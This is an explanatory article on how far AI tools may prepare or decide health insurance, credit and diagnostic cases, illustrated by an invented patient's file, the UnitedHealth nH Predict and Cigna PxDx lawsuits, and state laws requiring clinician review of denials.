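# Who decides when AI prepares the case: insurance claims, credit and medical diagnosis

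## What it means to prepare a case and what it means to decide it

Before a health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, a bank turns down a loan or a doctor settles on a diagnosis, somebody has to collect the person's records, read them, compare them with a set of criteria and form a view of the likely answer. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do most of that work. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large American health insurers in which 44% reported using AI to adjudicate claims and 37% reported using it for prior authorization, an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Regulators, courts and liability insurers now have to work out how much of the decision a person must still make.

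Preparing a case covers gathering and summarising documents, flagging gaps and inconsistencies, matching the facts to criteria, recommending an outcome and drafting the letter. A binding decision is the act that changes a person's legal or medical position, such as a refusal to pay, a refusal to lend or a diagnosis that someone acts on. A binding decision that goes against the person, such as a denial, reduction or refusal, is an adverse decision. Many rules call for a named decider, an identifiable person who has authority over the outcome and answers for it. Preparation and decision are easy to tell apart in definitions but harder to separate in a working file, as an invented example shows.

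### One file, from request to appeal

Ruth Adler is 81 and broke her hip in a fall. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, so a private insurer provides her Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The plan approved 14 days in a skilled nursing facility, where she has physiotherapy every day. On day 10, the facility asks the plan to pay for 20 more. Insurers call this concurrent review because Ruth is already receiving the care. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from an American health policy organisation, distinguishes it from prior authorization before care and retrospective review after it. The plan must decide whether the extra days are medically necessary, meaning that her condition justifies them.

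At intake, software turns the request into a record and puts it in a queue. This doesn't commit anyone to a decision, but it starts the time limit for making one. Under a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2024), which runs Medicare, plans have seven calendar days to answer a standard prior authorization request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. For Ruth, the pressing date is day 14, when her approved block runs out.

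Next the software extracts Ruth's diagnosis, her drugs, how far she can walk and whether she can manage stairs from about 140 pages of records. It finds no recent occupational therapy assessment and automatically requests one from the facility. It also flags that a nurse recorded on day 8 that Ruth walks to the bathroom alone, while the physiotherapist recorded on day 9 that she needs one person's help. (The nurse had copied a line that described Ruth before her fall.) Then the software writes a half-page summary. None of these steps has changed Ruth's position, and a person could still catch any mistake.

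The software now matches the summary against coverage criteria. Companies already sell this step for this kind of care. Carelon's product page, *Facility-Based Post-Acute Solution*, describes an automated platform that reviews requests in real time. According to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to Medicare Advantage plans, any internal criteria must be public, and a plan may not use AI to shift them over time or to apply unpublished ones. Plans made matching errors well before the current tools. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, found in 2022 that 13% of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied had met Medicare's coverage rules. One common cause was that plans applied clinical criteria that those rules do not contain.

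The software predicts from the records of similar patients that Ruth will go home on day 14, and it recommends refusing the 20 days. Under the CMS memo, a plan may use such a prediction but may not end post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) on that basis alone; it must first reassess the individual patient. naviHealth, which makes a prediction tool called nH Predict, describes its output as "estimates only" in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. The software then drafts a refusal letter that gives reasons. The recommendation and the draft aren't binding either, and the plan could delete both without Ruth ever knowing.

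Federal law requires a person at the sign-off stage. If a plan expects to issue a wholly or partly adverse decision on medical necessity, a physician or other appropriate health professional with relevant expertise and a current licence must review it first, under a regulation that FindLaw reproduces. Granting Ruth 7 of her 20 days would count as partly adverse. In the file, the doctor who signs the refusal comes closest to being a named decider.

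Ruth's position stays the same even after that signature, until the facility gives her written notice. The facility must do this no later than two days before coverage ends, and the notice must state the date from which she will owe the cost. Under the termination rule, also on FindLaw, the notice is not valid until Ruth or her representative has signed and dated it, and the plan keeps paying until two days after valid notice.

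A plan can also bind a patient by doing nothing, so a binding decision doesn't require anyone to sign anything. If Ruth's 14 days simply ran out, the lapse would count as a termination under the same rule. A plan's failure to answer a request on time is also an adverse decision open to appeal, under the regulation on deadlines and notices on FindLaw.

Approvals also bind the plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prior authorization* section, if the plan had granted the 20 days, it could not later have refused payment for lack of medical necessity, and it could have reopened the decision only for good cause or on reliable evidence of fraud or similar fault. An approval is weaker in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) calls it a "provisional affirmation".

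When Ruth appeals, an independent reviewer hears the case on a fast track, and the plan has to prove that ending coverage is correct. Software can help her too. KFF describes tools that draft appeal letters from a patient's records and plan documents. A ruling in her favour restores her coverage, but the plan can send a new notice days later.

### How preparation can settle the outcome before sign-off

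The plan can truthfully say that a doctor decided Ruth's case, but the doctor may have had little left to decide.

Suppose she sees the eight pages that the software ranked as most relevant, and these include the nurse's entry but omit the physiotherapist's. She can reason well from those pages and still reach the wrong decision about Ruth because of the missing entry, and nothing on her screen would show that it was missing.

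Now suppose both entries reach her, but in a summary that reads "Walks independently per nursing; therapy notes variable." Each half is defensible, but together they make a refusal look routine. "Needs help to walk; one nursing entry conflicts" would have sent her back to the notes. Mello and colleagues worry that when AI tools assemble the evidence and write the summary, reviewers may start with a preconceived idea of the right answer. They present this as a concern, not a measured effect, and say that concrete evidence on how well such tools work in insurance remains scarce. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the complex ones without an AI-curated summary or a recommended denial. They accept that this would save less time.

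The third route is the pre-filled answer. The doctor's form opens with the refusal box ticked and the letter attached. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she must write a rationale. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, would also push her towards agreeing. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a similar concern about WISeR, a pilot in which technology companies have reviewed requests for certain services in traditional Medicare in six states since January 2026. Critics doubt that a clinician's final determination is enough of a safeguard, especially under a heavy workload. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* gives CMS's position that recommendations for non-payment must come from licensed clinicians, which can be true even if the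 critics are right. The Medicare Advantage regulation makes the problem worse because it requires a clinician's involvement only once the plan *expects* to refuse, so the files that must reach Ruth's doctor already lean towards refusal.

The timing of reviews can determine the outcome of a case even if each review is sound. Recovery from a broken hip takes weeks, but a plan can end coverage on two days' notice. The best figures come from Acentra Health, a contractor that hears appeals against these terminations in 29 states, and are reported in *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026). Among Medicare Advantage patients, 27% of termination notices were repeats within the same nursing-home stay, often at regular intervals such as a week, and one patient received 12. Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77% of the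 repeat appeals.

A patient with a good case can become too exhausted to keep appealing. Lipschutz also describes an 82-year-old woman whose doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks of care. Her first notice came after seven days. Over the following six weeks she appealed six denials, spending an estimated 20 hours a week on the appeals, and she left the facility after the last one.

Lipschutz writes for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients. Acentra sees only the people who appeal, so its percentages do not apply to all terminations. They also do not establish that software picked the dates, but they make it plausible that whoever sets the review dates has real power over the outcome. CMS seems to have recognized the problem. Since January 2025, its guidance has required a plan that lost an earlier appeal in the same episode of care to state what has changed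 in the patient's condition if she appeals a new notice.

This is why some laws require more than a signature. Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. Ruth's doctor has the authority and presumably the competence, but she lacks the physiotherapist's note and may lack the time. A decision with legal or similarly significant effect is solely automated if no person takes a meaningful part in it, even if a doctor signs it.

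### Who decided, who must explain, who pays

In Ruth's case, the questions of who made the decision, who must explain it and who pays if it is wrong have different answers. People who argue about such files often treat the first question as if it settled the other two.

The doctor signed, though the determination legally belongs to the health plan, and if she only clicked through, the outcome came mostly from the software's recommendation. Medical products also differ in who decides. Clinical decision support gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care and leaves the judgement to them, while an autonomous diagnostic device returns a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the data.

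The plan has the duty to explain. It must give specific reasons for a denial and, on a fast-track appeal, a detailed account of why the services are no longer necessary or covered. The facility delivers the notice but did not make the decision, and may well disagree with it. A duty to explain can exist even when no human decides. A United States lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, which tells the applicant of the refusal and its main reasons, even if software alone made the decision.

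Ruth owes the cost from the date on the notice unless she wins her appeal. Most patients never appeal. Lipschutz cites KFF's figures for 2024, when patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. But some of the denials that nobody appealed were surely wrong too, and those patients paid for the care themselves or went without it.

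The company that supplied the software may face different financial consequences, or none. WISeR vendors earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews, according to the National Law Review. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a refusal does not qualify for payment if a resubmission or an appeal has overturned it. That gives vendors a reason to avoid refusals that would be overturned, but losing the fee does not compensate a patient who waited two months for an injection.

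A rule that puts a doctor's name on every refusal addresses only who made the decision. Ruth still needs a second rule to get the reasons for the refusal, and a third to shift the cost.

### Why refusals get more protection than approvals

If the software had recommended granting all 20 days, the federal rule would not have required any clinician to look at the file. A commentator in ICD10monitor's *CMS Sends MA Plans a FAQ* says the tool can approve a case that meets the criteria, but a physician or rehabilitation nurse has to review it further if it does not. WISeR has the same design, with a clinician reviewing every potential denial.

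There are decent reasons for this. A wrongly refused patient goes without care, possibly permanently, whereas an insurer that wrongly approves a request loses some money and can adjust its own software. Most requests are also approved, so Mello and colleagues consider the clear ones well suited to automation.

Even when the asymmetry works as intended, software that can only approve requests still sorts people into those who get a quick answer and those who wait, and to a patient in pain the wait can feel much like a denial. Cohere Health, the WISeR vendor in Texas, says that it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. Yet federal and company officials estimated that only 62% of requests there were approved at the first attempt, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that relays Washington Post reporting.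 Some of the other requests were presumably incomplete or unjustified.

A wrong approval can hurt the patient as well as the payer, and overlooking this is the larger problem. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare officials want WISeR, among other aims, to protect patients from potentially unsafe or unneeded care. In the pilot's first six months, use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, relative to baseline and compared with other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers behind those numbers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

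In lending and prescribing the assumption is weaker still. A borrower who gets a loan she cannot repay may lose her home, but because the loan was approved, she receives no adverse action notice and has nothing to appeal. If a patient has started a second drug that interacts with his repeat prescription and the system renews the prescription automatically, he takes the tablets because they were approved. People who are wrongly refused usually have a motive to complain, while a wrong approval may go unnoticed until it causes harm. A rule that requires human review only for refusals leaves wrong approvals unchecked, but reviewing every approval by hand would lose most of the speed for which lenders and clinics bought the software.

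## Two lawsuits over who denied the claim: UnitedHealth and Cigna

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, Medicare Advantage patients like the fictional Ruth Adler, and the families of some who have died, accuse UnitedHealth of letting nH Predict decide when to stop paying for their care. UnitedHealth says doctors decided. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, before a federal court in California, doctors signed off on the denials but allegedly never opened the files. Neither court has ruled on the merits yet.

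Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the Minnesota case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle at home in May 2022. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), he could do no physical activity for about a month while the bones healed, and then began physiotherapy. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying more days were not medically necessary. His physiotherapist's notes still recorded "Paralysis/Weakness". His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in the facility a year later. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits the dates of coverage but denies that the company failed to review the records.

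### Who does what, on the company's account

nH Predict compares a patient with earlier ones. The complaint says that it matches diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function against a database of six million patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) has the fullest list of what comes out:

- an estimated length of stay in the skilled nursing facility, and how intensive the therapy there will be
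- the functional gains to expect during the stay
- the risk that the patient will go back to hospital
- the help that the patient will need from carers afterwards, and where similar patients went when they left

The memorandum then describes two groups of staff at naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the tool. (UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.)

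Care coordinators are licensed health professionals, such as nurses and physiotherapists. They use nH Predict to plan the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety devices, and to help set dates for reviewing the stay. Coordinators may not deny care. On a review date, they collect the facility's records and either approve more days or refer the case to a medical director.

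Medical directors, who are physicians, apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, and only they may deny a claim. The company says they do this without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each director.

The company also says that naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, and that coordinators have not used it in any part of their prior authorization reviews since May 2023 (which suggests they did before). That leaves the review of patients already in a skilled nursing facility, as Ruth was.

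Citing a July 2024 brief, the court wrote in its 2025 ruling on the motion to dismiss that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict". In its 2026 memorandum, the company describes several uses. The earlier denial was most likely about coverage decisions only, but the difference matters because the uses the company now describes are the ones through which a prediction could affect the outcome.

Even if everything in the memorandum is true, the tool could still affect Ruth's claim by helping to set the date of the review. It estimates that she will go home on day 14, so her coordinator schedules a review for day 12. The coordinator can't tell from the records whether Ruth still needs daily skilled care, so she is referred to a medical director, who has never seen the estimate. He reads the file carefully and denies the claim. On day 20 the same doctor, equally careful, might have had a much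 clearer file, or Ruth might already have gone home.

UnitedHealth can fairly reply that a plan has to review long stays at some point, and that Medicare itself requires periodic assessments in these facilities. A review date based on the recoveries of similar patients is arguably better than one a coordinator picks out of habit, and an early review can still end in approval. So the schedule alone doesn't show that the tool decided anything. Whether it did depends largely on how free the coordinators were to depart from the schedule.

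### The 1% target

The two sides contradict each other on that point. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* summarises the central finding of a 2023 investigation by the news site STAT. Internal documents showed that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection in days. The complaint repeats this and alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed staff who deviated. UnitedHealth has called the tool merely "a guide". In its answer to the complaint, it denies the paragraph about the target in a single line, without saying what targets, if any, it did set.

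The target presumably applied to the average across many patients. It would make no sense for one patient, because one per cent of a 14-day stay is less than three and a half hours. If so, a coordinator could let one patient stay longer as long as others left sooner.

A coordinator under that kind of pressure can't deny care. When a facility wants to keep a patient longer than projected, she can either approve the extra time or refer the case to a medical director, and only a referral can bring the stay back towards the projected date. So the limit on her authority doesn't rebut the allegation about the target. If the target existed, it would have led coordinators to refer more cases to medical directors, and to refer them earlier.

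Managers could have a more innocent reason to track the gap between projected and actual days. Patients sometimes stay too long because nobody has ordered a ramp or found a home carer, and the gap could help managers find such delays. UnitedHealth describes the tool's purpose in roughly this way. The alleged dismissals would be hard to reconcile with this explanation, so the records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators are probably the most important documents in the case.

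Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, damaged her knee and an artery in her leg in August 2023, and her doctor expected her to need about three months of care. UnitedHealth gave notice after two weeks. She appealed, and the independent reviewer ruled for her on 27 September, but the complaint says a second notice had reached her the day before. She lost her next appeal in October, when she still could not walk, and paid about $10,000 herself. After each refusal she asked which doctor had decided, and the company allegedly would not tell her. If that is right, a physician may well have made the decision, but she had no way to find out who it was or ask them about it.

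### Why the case turns on one sentence in the policy

The complaint made seven claims under state law, most of which challenged how UnitedHealth makes coverage decisions. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of them in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The Medicare Act displaces state law that regulates the same subject matter as the federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans, and those standards already govern what a plan must cover and how it must reach its decisions. To find that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith, for example, the court would have had to judge whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. The judge held that federal law governs those questions. The claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes failed for much the same reason.

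Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which is a duty not to defeat the purpose of one's own contract. Both rest on the plan's coverage documents, which told members that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive" and did not mention artificial intelligence. The claims survived because a court can decide whether a company kept its written promise without considering Medicare's standards. The judge refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider, but clarified in June 2025 that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of the terms in those documents.

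These claims rest on a narrow ground, the insurer's promise that a doctor would decide. The insurer would keep that promise even if the doctor wrongly denied care, but would break it if software made the decision, even if the software refused only care that nobody needed. A trial on these claims would therefore not settle whether Gene Lokken should have had more physiotherapy, or even whether nH Predict predicts well. An insurer whose documents didn't specify who decides would presumably face no such claim, although the federal rule on clinician review would still bind it.

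The parties will also have to argue over what "make decisions" means. UnitedHealth can say that coordinators are clinical staff, that medical directors are physicians and that no one else made decisions. The plaintiffs need to show that these people made the decisions in name only. Proof that the tool influenced a doctor might not be enough, since doctors also use lab results and guidelines, and nobody says that a guideline made the decision. Proof that staff could not depart from the prediction without risking their jobs would be much stronger.

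The plaintiffs also cite a term requiring the company to list all the grounds for a denial in writing. That requirement could matter even if a physician made the decision. If the prediction was part of the reason a patient's coverage ended, a letter that mentioned only medical necessity arguably left out a ground.

Medicare law normally requires patients to finish the whole appeals process before suing, and none of these patients had. Tunheim waived the requirement for two reasons. First, patients who go without care while they appeal can suffer harm that later payment does not repair. Second, the complaint alleges that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins and pays the few claims that get near the last stage, so that hardly anyone could finish. A judge has to assume that such allegations are true at this point in a lawsuit, and Tunheim did not find that they were.

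### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted discovery to begin with only the question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025 and let the plaintiffs seek evidence on the whole proposed class. On 9 March 2026, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), she ruled on seven categories of documents and granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request in each.

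| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of claims | Policies and training material for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017; everything that analyses or discusses nH Predict | Files on other types of facility; documents on compliance with accepted standards of medical practice |
| Development of the tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its makers meant it to supplant physicians, and who they were | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
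| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying it to deal with post-acute claims and on projected savings from such claims | The company's valuation, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Papers on government investigations of nH Predict or AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee |
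| Internal oversight | The work of the company's AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the members' names | Nothing |
| People behind the notices | Names and contact details of the directors and coordinators involved for 300 class members; everyone who trains staff in using the tool | The same details for the whole class, which would cover thousands of employees |

UnitedHealth began using nH Predict on 1 July 2019 and argued that nothing earlier was relevant. Elkins disagreed, because the plaintiffs are entitled to compare practice before and after that date. She cited a Senate investigation from October 2024, which found that the company's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. That is suggestive, but naviHealth's staff, procedures and software all arrived together, so the figure can't show which of them caused the increase. Older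 policies and evaluation forms might show which one did.

The court's refusal to order disclosure of the source code follows from the narrow contract claim. That claim concerns whether physicians made the decisions, so the plaintiffs need to know how staff treated the prediction, not how the software computed it. As a result, this lawsuit may never produce a proper measurement of the tool's accuracy.

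The court could learn a good deal from the 300 files, though they will be hard to interpret. If most denials fell close to the predicted discharge date, the plaintiffs would say that staff obeyed the tool, and UnitedHealth could say that the tool was good at predicting when patients would recover. The files of patients who had a setback, such as a second fall or an infection, would be more informative. If their coverage continued well past the original estimate, the coordinators were using judgement. If it stopped near the estimate anyway, the claim that physicians assessed each patient individually would be much harder to believe.

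### Where the case stands

Elkins gave the company 21 days to comply, but the deadline moved to 29 April, according to an InsuranceNewsNet headline. The next big step is class certification, the court's permission for a few plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the class certification motion and said the case should be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027.

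Those dates may slip because of an argument in August about damages. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked to add the filed-rate doctrine as a new defence. Under this doctrine, courts will not award damages that amount to second-guessing a price that a company has filed with a regulator. It matters here because the plaintiffs want to base their damages on premiums. They say that members paid for a plan in which clinicians would review claims, received something worth less, and should get the difference back.

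This theory helps the plaintiffs because, under it, every member overpaid in the same way, whether or not the denial of a particular claim was medically right. The court would not have to reopen thousands of files. But the premiums come from bids that insurers submit to CMS, so a court that called them too high might be revising a filed price. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiffs could seek compensation for the breach itself. The court would then probably have to determine what each patient lost, which would make it harder for the plaintiffs to proceed as a class.

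The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argued mainly that the company had raised the defence too late. The deadline for amendments had passed more than a year before, the company's first answer had listed 23 other defences, and its lawyers had named this one in May but waited until August to file. The plaintiffs also said they would have sought evidence on what UnitedHealth had disclosed to the agencies, because another Minnesota decision had held that the doctrine does not protect a practice the regulator never heard about. Elkins granted the motion after a 41-minute hearing on 1 September. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), which is the minute entry, gives no reasons and says no written order will follow. It also moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose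 new dates for the rest. UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days later. The ruling allows the company to plead the defence but does not decide whether the defence is valid.

The class definition could also cause trouble. It covers people who had benefits denied "due to" the company's use of nH Predict since November 2019. To know who belongs to the class, the court would already have to know which denials the tool caused, which is the main dispute in the case.

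### Testing the "90% error rate"

The most quoted number in the case, nH Predict's alleged 90% error rate, has weak support. The complaint opens by alleging that UnitedHealth knows of this error rate, but supports the figure only much later, with a statement that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. The plaintiffs make that statement only "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for facts they expect to prove but do not yet know at first hand. The complaint also says that roughly 0.2% of patients appeal, but its footnote for that figure cites a KFF study of individual plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not of Medicare Advantage plans.

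If both figures are accurate, 2 patients appeal out of every 1,000 denials, and on average 1.8 of them win. Nobody has checked the other 998 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

KFF's 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage are a better starting point. 11.5% of denials were appealed, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 1,000 denials produce 115 appeals and about 93 reversals, so the share of wrong denials is between 9% and 98%. The lower limit is now high enough to be worrying, but the range is still very wide.

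More appeals of the same kind would not do much to narrow the uncertainty about the error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, so even a 12% appeal rate means nearly 400,000 appeals. That would be far more than enough if they were a random sample, but people choose whether to appeal. The reversal rate is higher than the true error rate if mostly people with strong cases appeal, and the bias runs the other way if very ill patients with strong cases can't manage to. Measuring the error rate requires reviewing denials whether or not anyone appealed them. The US health department's inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage as a whole and found a rate of 13%. That figure isn't specific to nH Predict, but it shows how far apart the reversal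 rate and the error rate can be.

The newsletter also reports federal findings that are more troubling for UnitedHealth than the complaint's own figure. Investigators found that about 95% of the skilled-nursing denials that patients appealed ended in approval, and for requests that naviHealth processed, the plans reversed 97%. The naviHealth figure isn't purely about UnitedHealth, because naviHealth also works for other insurers, including Humana, which faces a similar suit. Still, such frequent reversals are a reason to distrust the initial denials.

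Even so, a denial can be reversed because the doctor was wrong, because the facility sent in a missing record, or because the plan decided that the claim wasn't worth fighting over. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth deliberately gives in when an appeal reaches an administrative law judge, to keep cases from going further. If that's true, reversals at that level reflect litigation strategy, and the plaintiffs can't also use them as evidence that the original denials were mistaken.

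The named plaintiffs' own appeals don't look like a 90% success rate either. Darlene Buckner, who was recovering from open-heart surgery, won hers within about a day. Kell won one and then lost at two levels. Carol Clemens lost in December 2023 and twice in February 2024, and Frank Perry lost in May, in the autumn and in December of 2023. A few people who chose to sue are not a representative sample. But Buckner was contesting a refusal to admit her to a facility, while Clemens and Perry were contesting decisions to end a stay, so it seems unwise to apply a reversal rate from one kind of dispute to the other. Buckner was refused in November 2023, and the company says coordinators had already stopped using nH Predict for admission requests by then.

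An appeal tests the denial, not the forecast. If the tool estimated 14 days and the patient needed 20, the forecast was six days off. Calculating an error rate for nH Predict would require comparing estimated stays with needed stays for all its patients, including the many whose care continued without dispute. UnitedHealth adds in its answer that the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

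### PxDx: a signature on a batch

A doctor's claim to Cigna carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of conditions for which Cigna accepts that procedure. This needs no forecast or database of past patients. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes into a batch for refusal, which a Cigna physician signs off.

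Suppose a doctor finds a lump in a patient's neck and orders a thyroid scan, but her office enters only the code for a sore throat. The software correctly flags that the codes don't match. The doctor's notes would explain the scan, but a physician who approves a list of mismatches never reads them.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused about 300,000 claims in this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the lawsuit describes batches handled at about one claim a second. The 1.2-second average is the time doctors spent on sign-off divided by the number of claims in the batches. Nobody can read a medical file that quickly, so the average is good evidence that the doctors did not assess patients individually. It doesn't show how many of the refusals were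 wrong, since some of the claims surely had the wrong code or no good reason behind them.

Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that involves no AI and helps to pay doctors faster. It also stresses that the check comes after treatment, so no one goes without care because of it. That timing is a real difference from Lokken's case, but patients can still be left with the bill.

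The California case has reached class certification, a stage the Minnesota case is approaching. Hoff (2026) reports for the legal news service Law360 that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million members, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. The argument is understandable, because hardly anyone would sue over one unpaid test, though people do hire lawyers over sums like the more than $12,000 a month that Gene Lokken's family paid.

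### Influence before the signature, or nothing behind it

By UnitedHealth's account, its medical directors have everything that meaningful human involvement requires. The plaintiffs' best argument is that the prediction had already influenced the outcome before the doctor decided, through the review dates and the alleged target, and that even a careful doctor could not undo this. Cigna's physicians had the authority and presumably the competence, but if the allegations are true, they lacked the patient's file and the time to read it. A rule requiring doctors to open the file before denying a claim would address what Cigna allegedly did, but UnitedHealth says its doctors already do this.

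The evidence also differs. Computer logs may well record whether a Cigna doctor opened a file. Whether nH Predict steered a UnitedHealth doctor depends on what the doctor would have decided without it, on another day or with a different set of referrals, which no log records.

This also affects the two requests to sue as a class, because a class needs a common question with a common answer. If Cigna's doctors opened none of the files for the 3 million proposed members, the plaintiffs have such a question almost by definition. UnitedHealth can say that its physicians judged every patient separately. If true, that rebuts the allegation of breach and is also a reason to make each patient sue alone. The plaintiffs could respond by showing that a single policy, such as the 1% target, shaped all those judgements.

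## Laws that require a clinician to deny health coverage

Several American states now limit how far health insurers may rely on software when denying care. Supporters describe these laws in similar terms, but some might permit what Cigna's doctors allegedly did, while others would forbid it. The mildest laws require only that AI not be the sole basis for a denial. Stricter laws require a licensed clinician to issue the denial, and the strictest also require that clinician to examine the individual case and form an independent judgement.

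Suppose Ruth Adler had broken her hip at 60, while covered by state-regulated commercial insurance. The software recommends refusing more days in the nursing facility. A licensed doctor in the right specialty glances at the half-page summary and clicks "deny" after ten seconds, without opening the records. Whether the insurer has broken the law depends on the state.

### AI may not be the sole basis

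Iowa's House File 2635, in force since July 2026, lets software do the initial review of a request. According to the National Law Review, the law bars AI from being the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading one. That ban alone would hardly constrain Ruth's insurer, which could point to the doctor's click. A patient's lawyer could reasonably reply that the software was still the only basis for the denial if the doctor added no reasoning of her own, but the lawyer would have to prove what she was thinking for ten seconds. Iowa therefore also requires a qualified reviewer or clinical peer to make the denial.

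Georgia's legislators started with similar wording and dropped it. An earlier Georgia General Assembly draft said that software could not be the "sole basis" of an adverse determination. Under the final text, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, software may not issue an adverse determination until a natural person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates". Nor may the software supersede the peer's judgement. The bill became Act 411 on 5 May 2026, according to BillTrack50, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. (A law firm's survey by Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, calls it SB 544, but the act itself bears the number 444.)

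The Georgia act doesn't define "participates" or expressly require the peer to approve anything. It is therefore looser than Silverboard and colleagues' summary, which describes it as requiring a licensed provider's review and approval. The software can't overrule the peer if he thinks Ruth should stay, but if he glances at a summary and raises no objection, the insurer can fairly argue that he participated.

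### A clinician must make the denial

In Illinois, software may approve a request for coverage or refer it to a clinician for possible denial, but may not deny it. *Public Act 103-0656* allows only a "clinical peer" to make an adverse determination on medical necessity. A peer must be in the same profession, and the same or a similar specialty, as the provider who typically manages the condition or treatment, so an eye surgeon could not deny Ruth's rehabilitation. The rule has applied since January 2025, and *215 ILCS 134/45* repeats it for insurers that use an automated process.

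Illinois also requires physicians with relevant board certifications to set the software's criteria and to verify that its results match them, before new criteria take effect and after anyone finds an error. But the clinical-peer rule doesn't specify what the peer has to read. Ruth's doctor has the right specialty and made the determination, so her ten-second click probably complies. The patient's best reply is that "making" a determination requires thinking about it. The argument over "make decisions" in the UnitedHealth case is similar.

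### A clinician must examine the case

California law already barred any "individual" other than a qualified clinician from denying care as medically unnecessary. An insurer could have argued that this rule didn't cover denials made by software, which isn't an individual. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) explicitly covers AI tools, which "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

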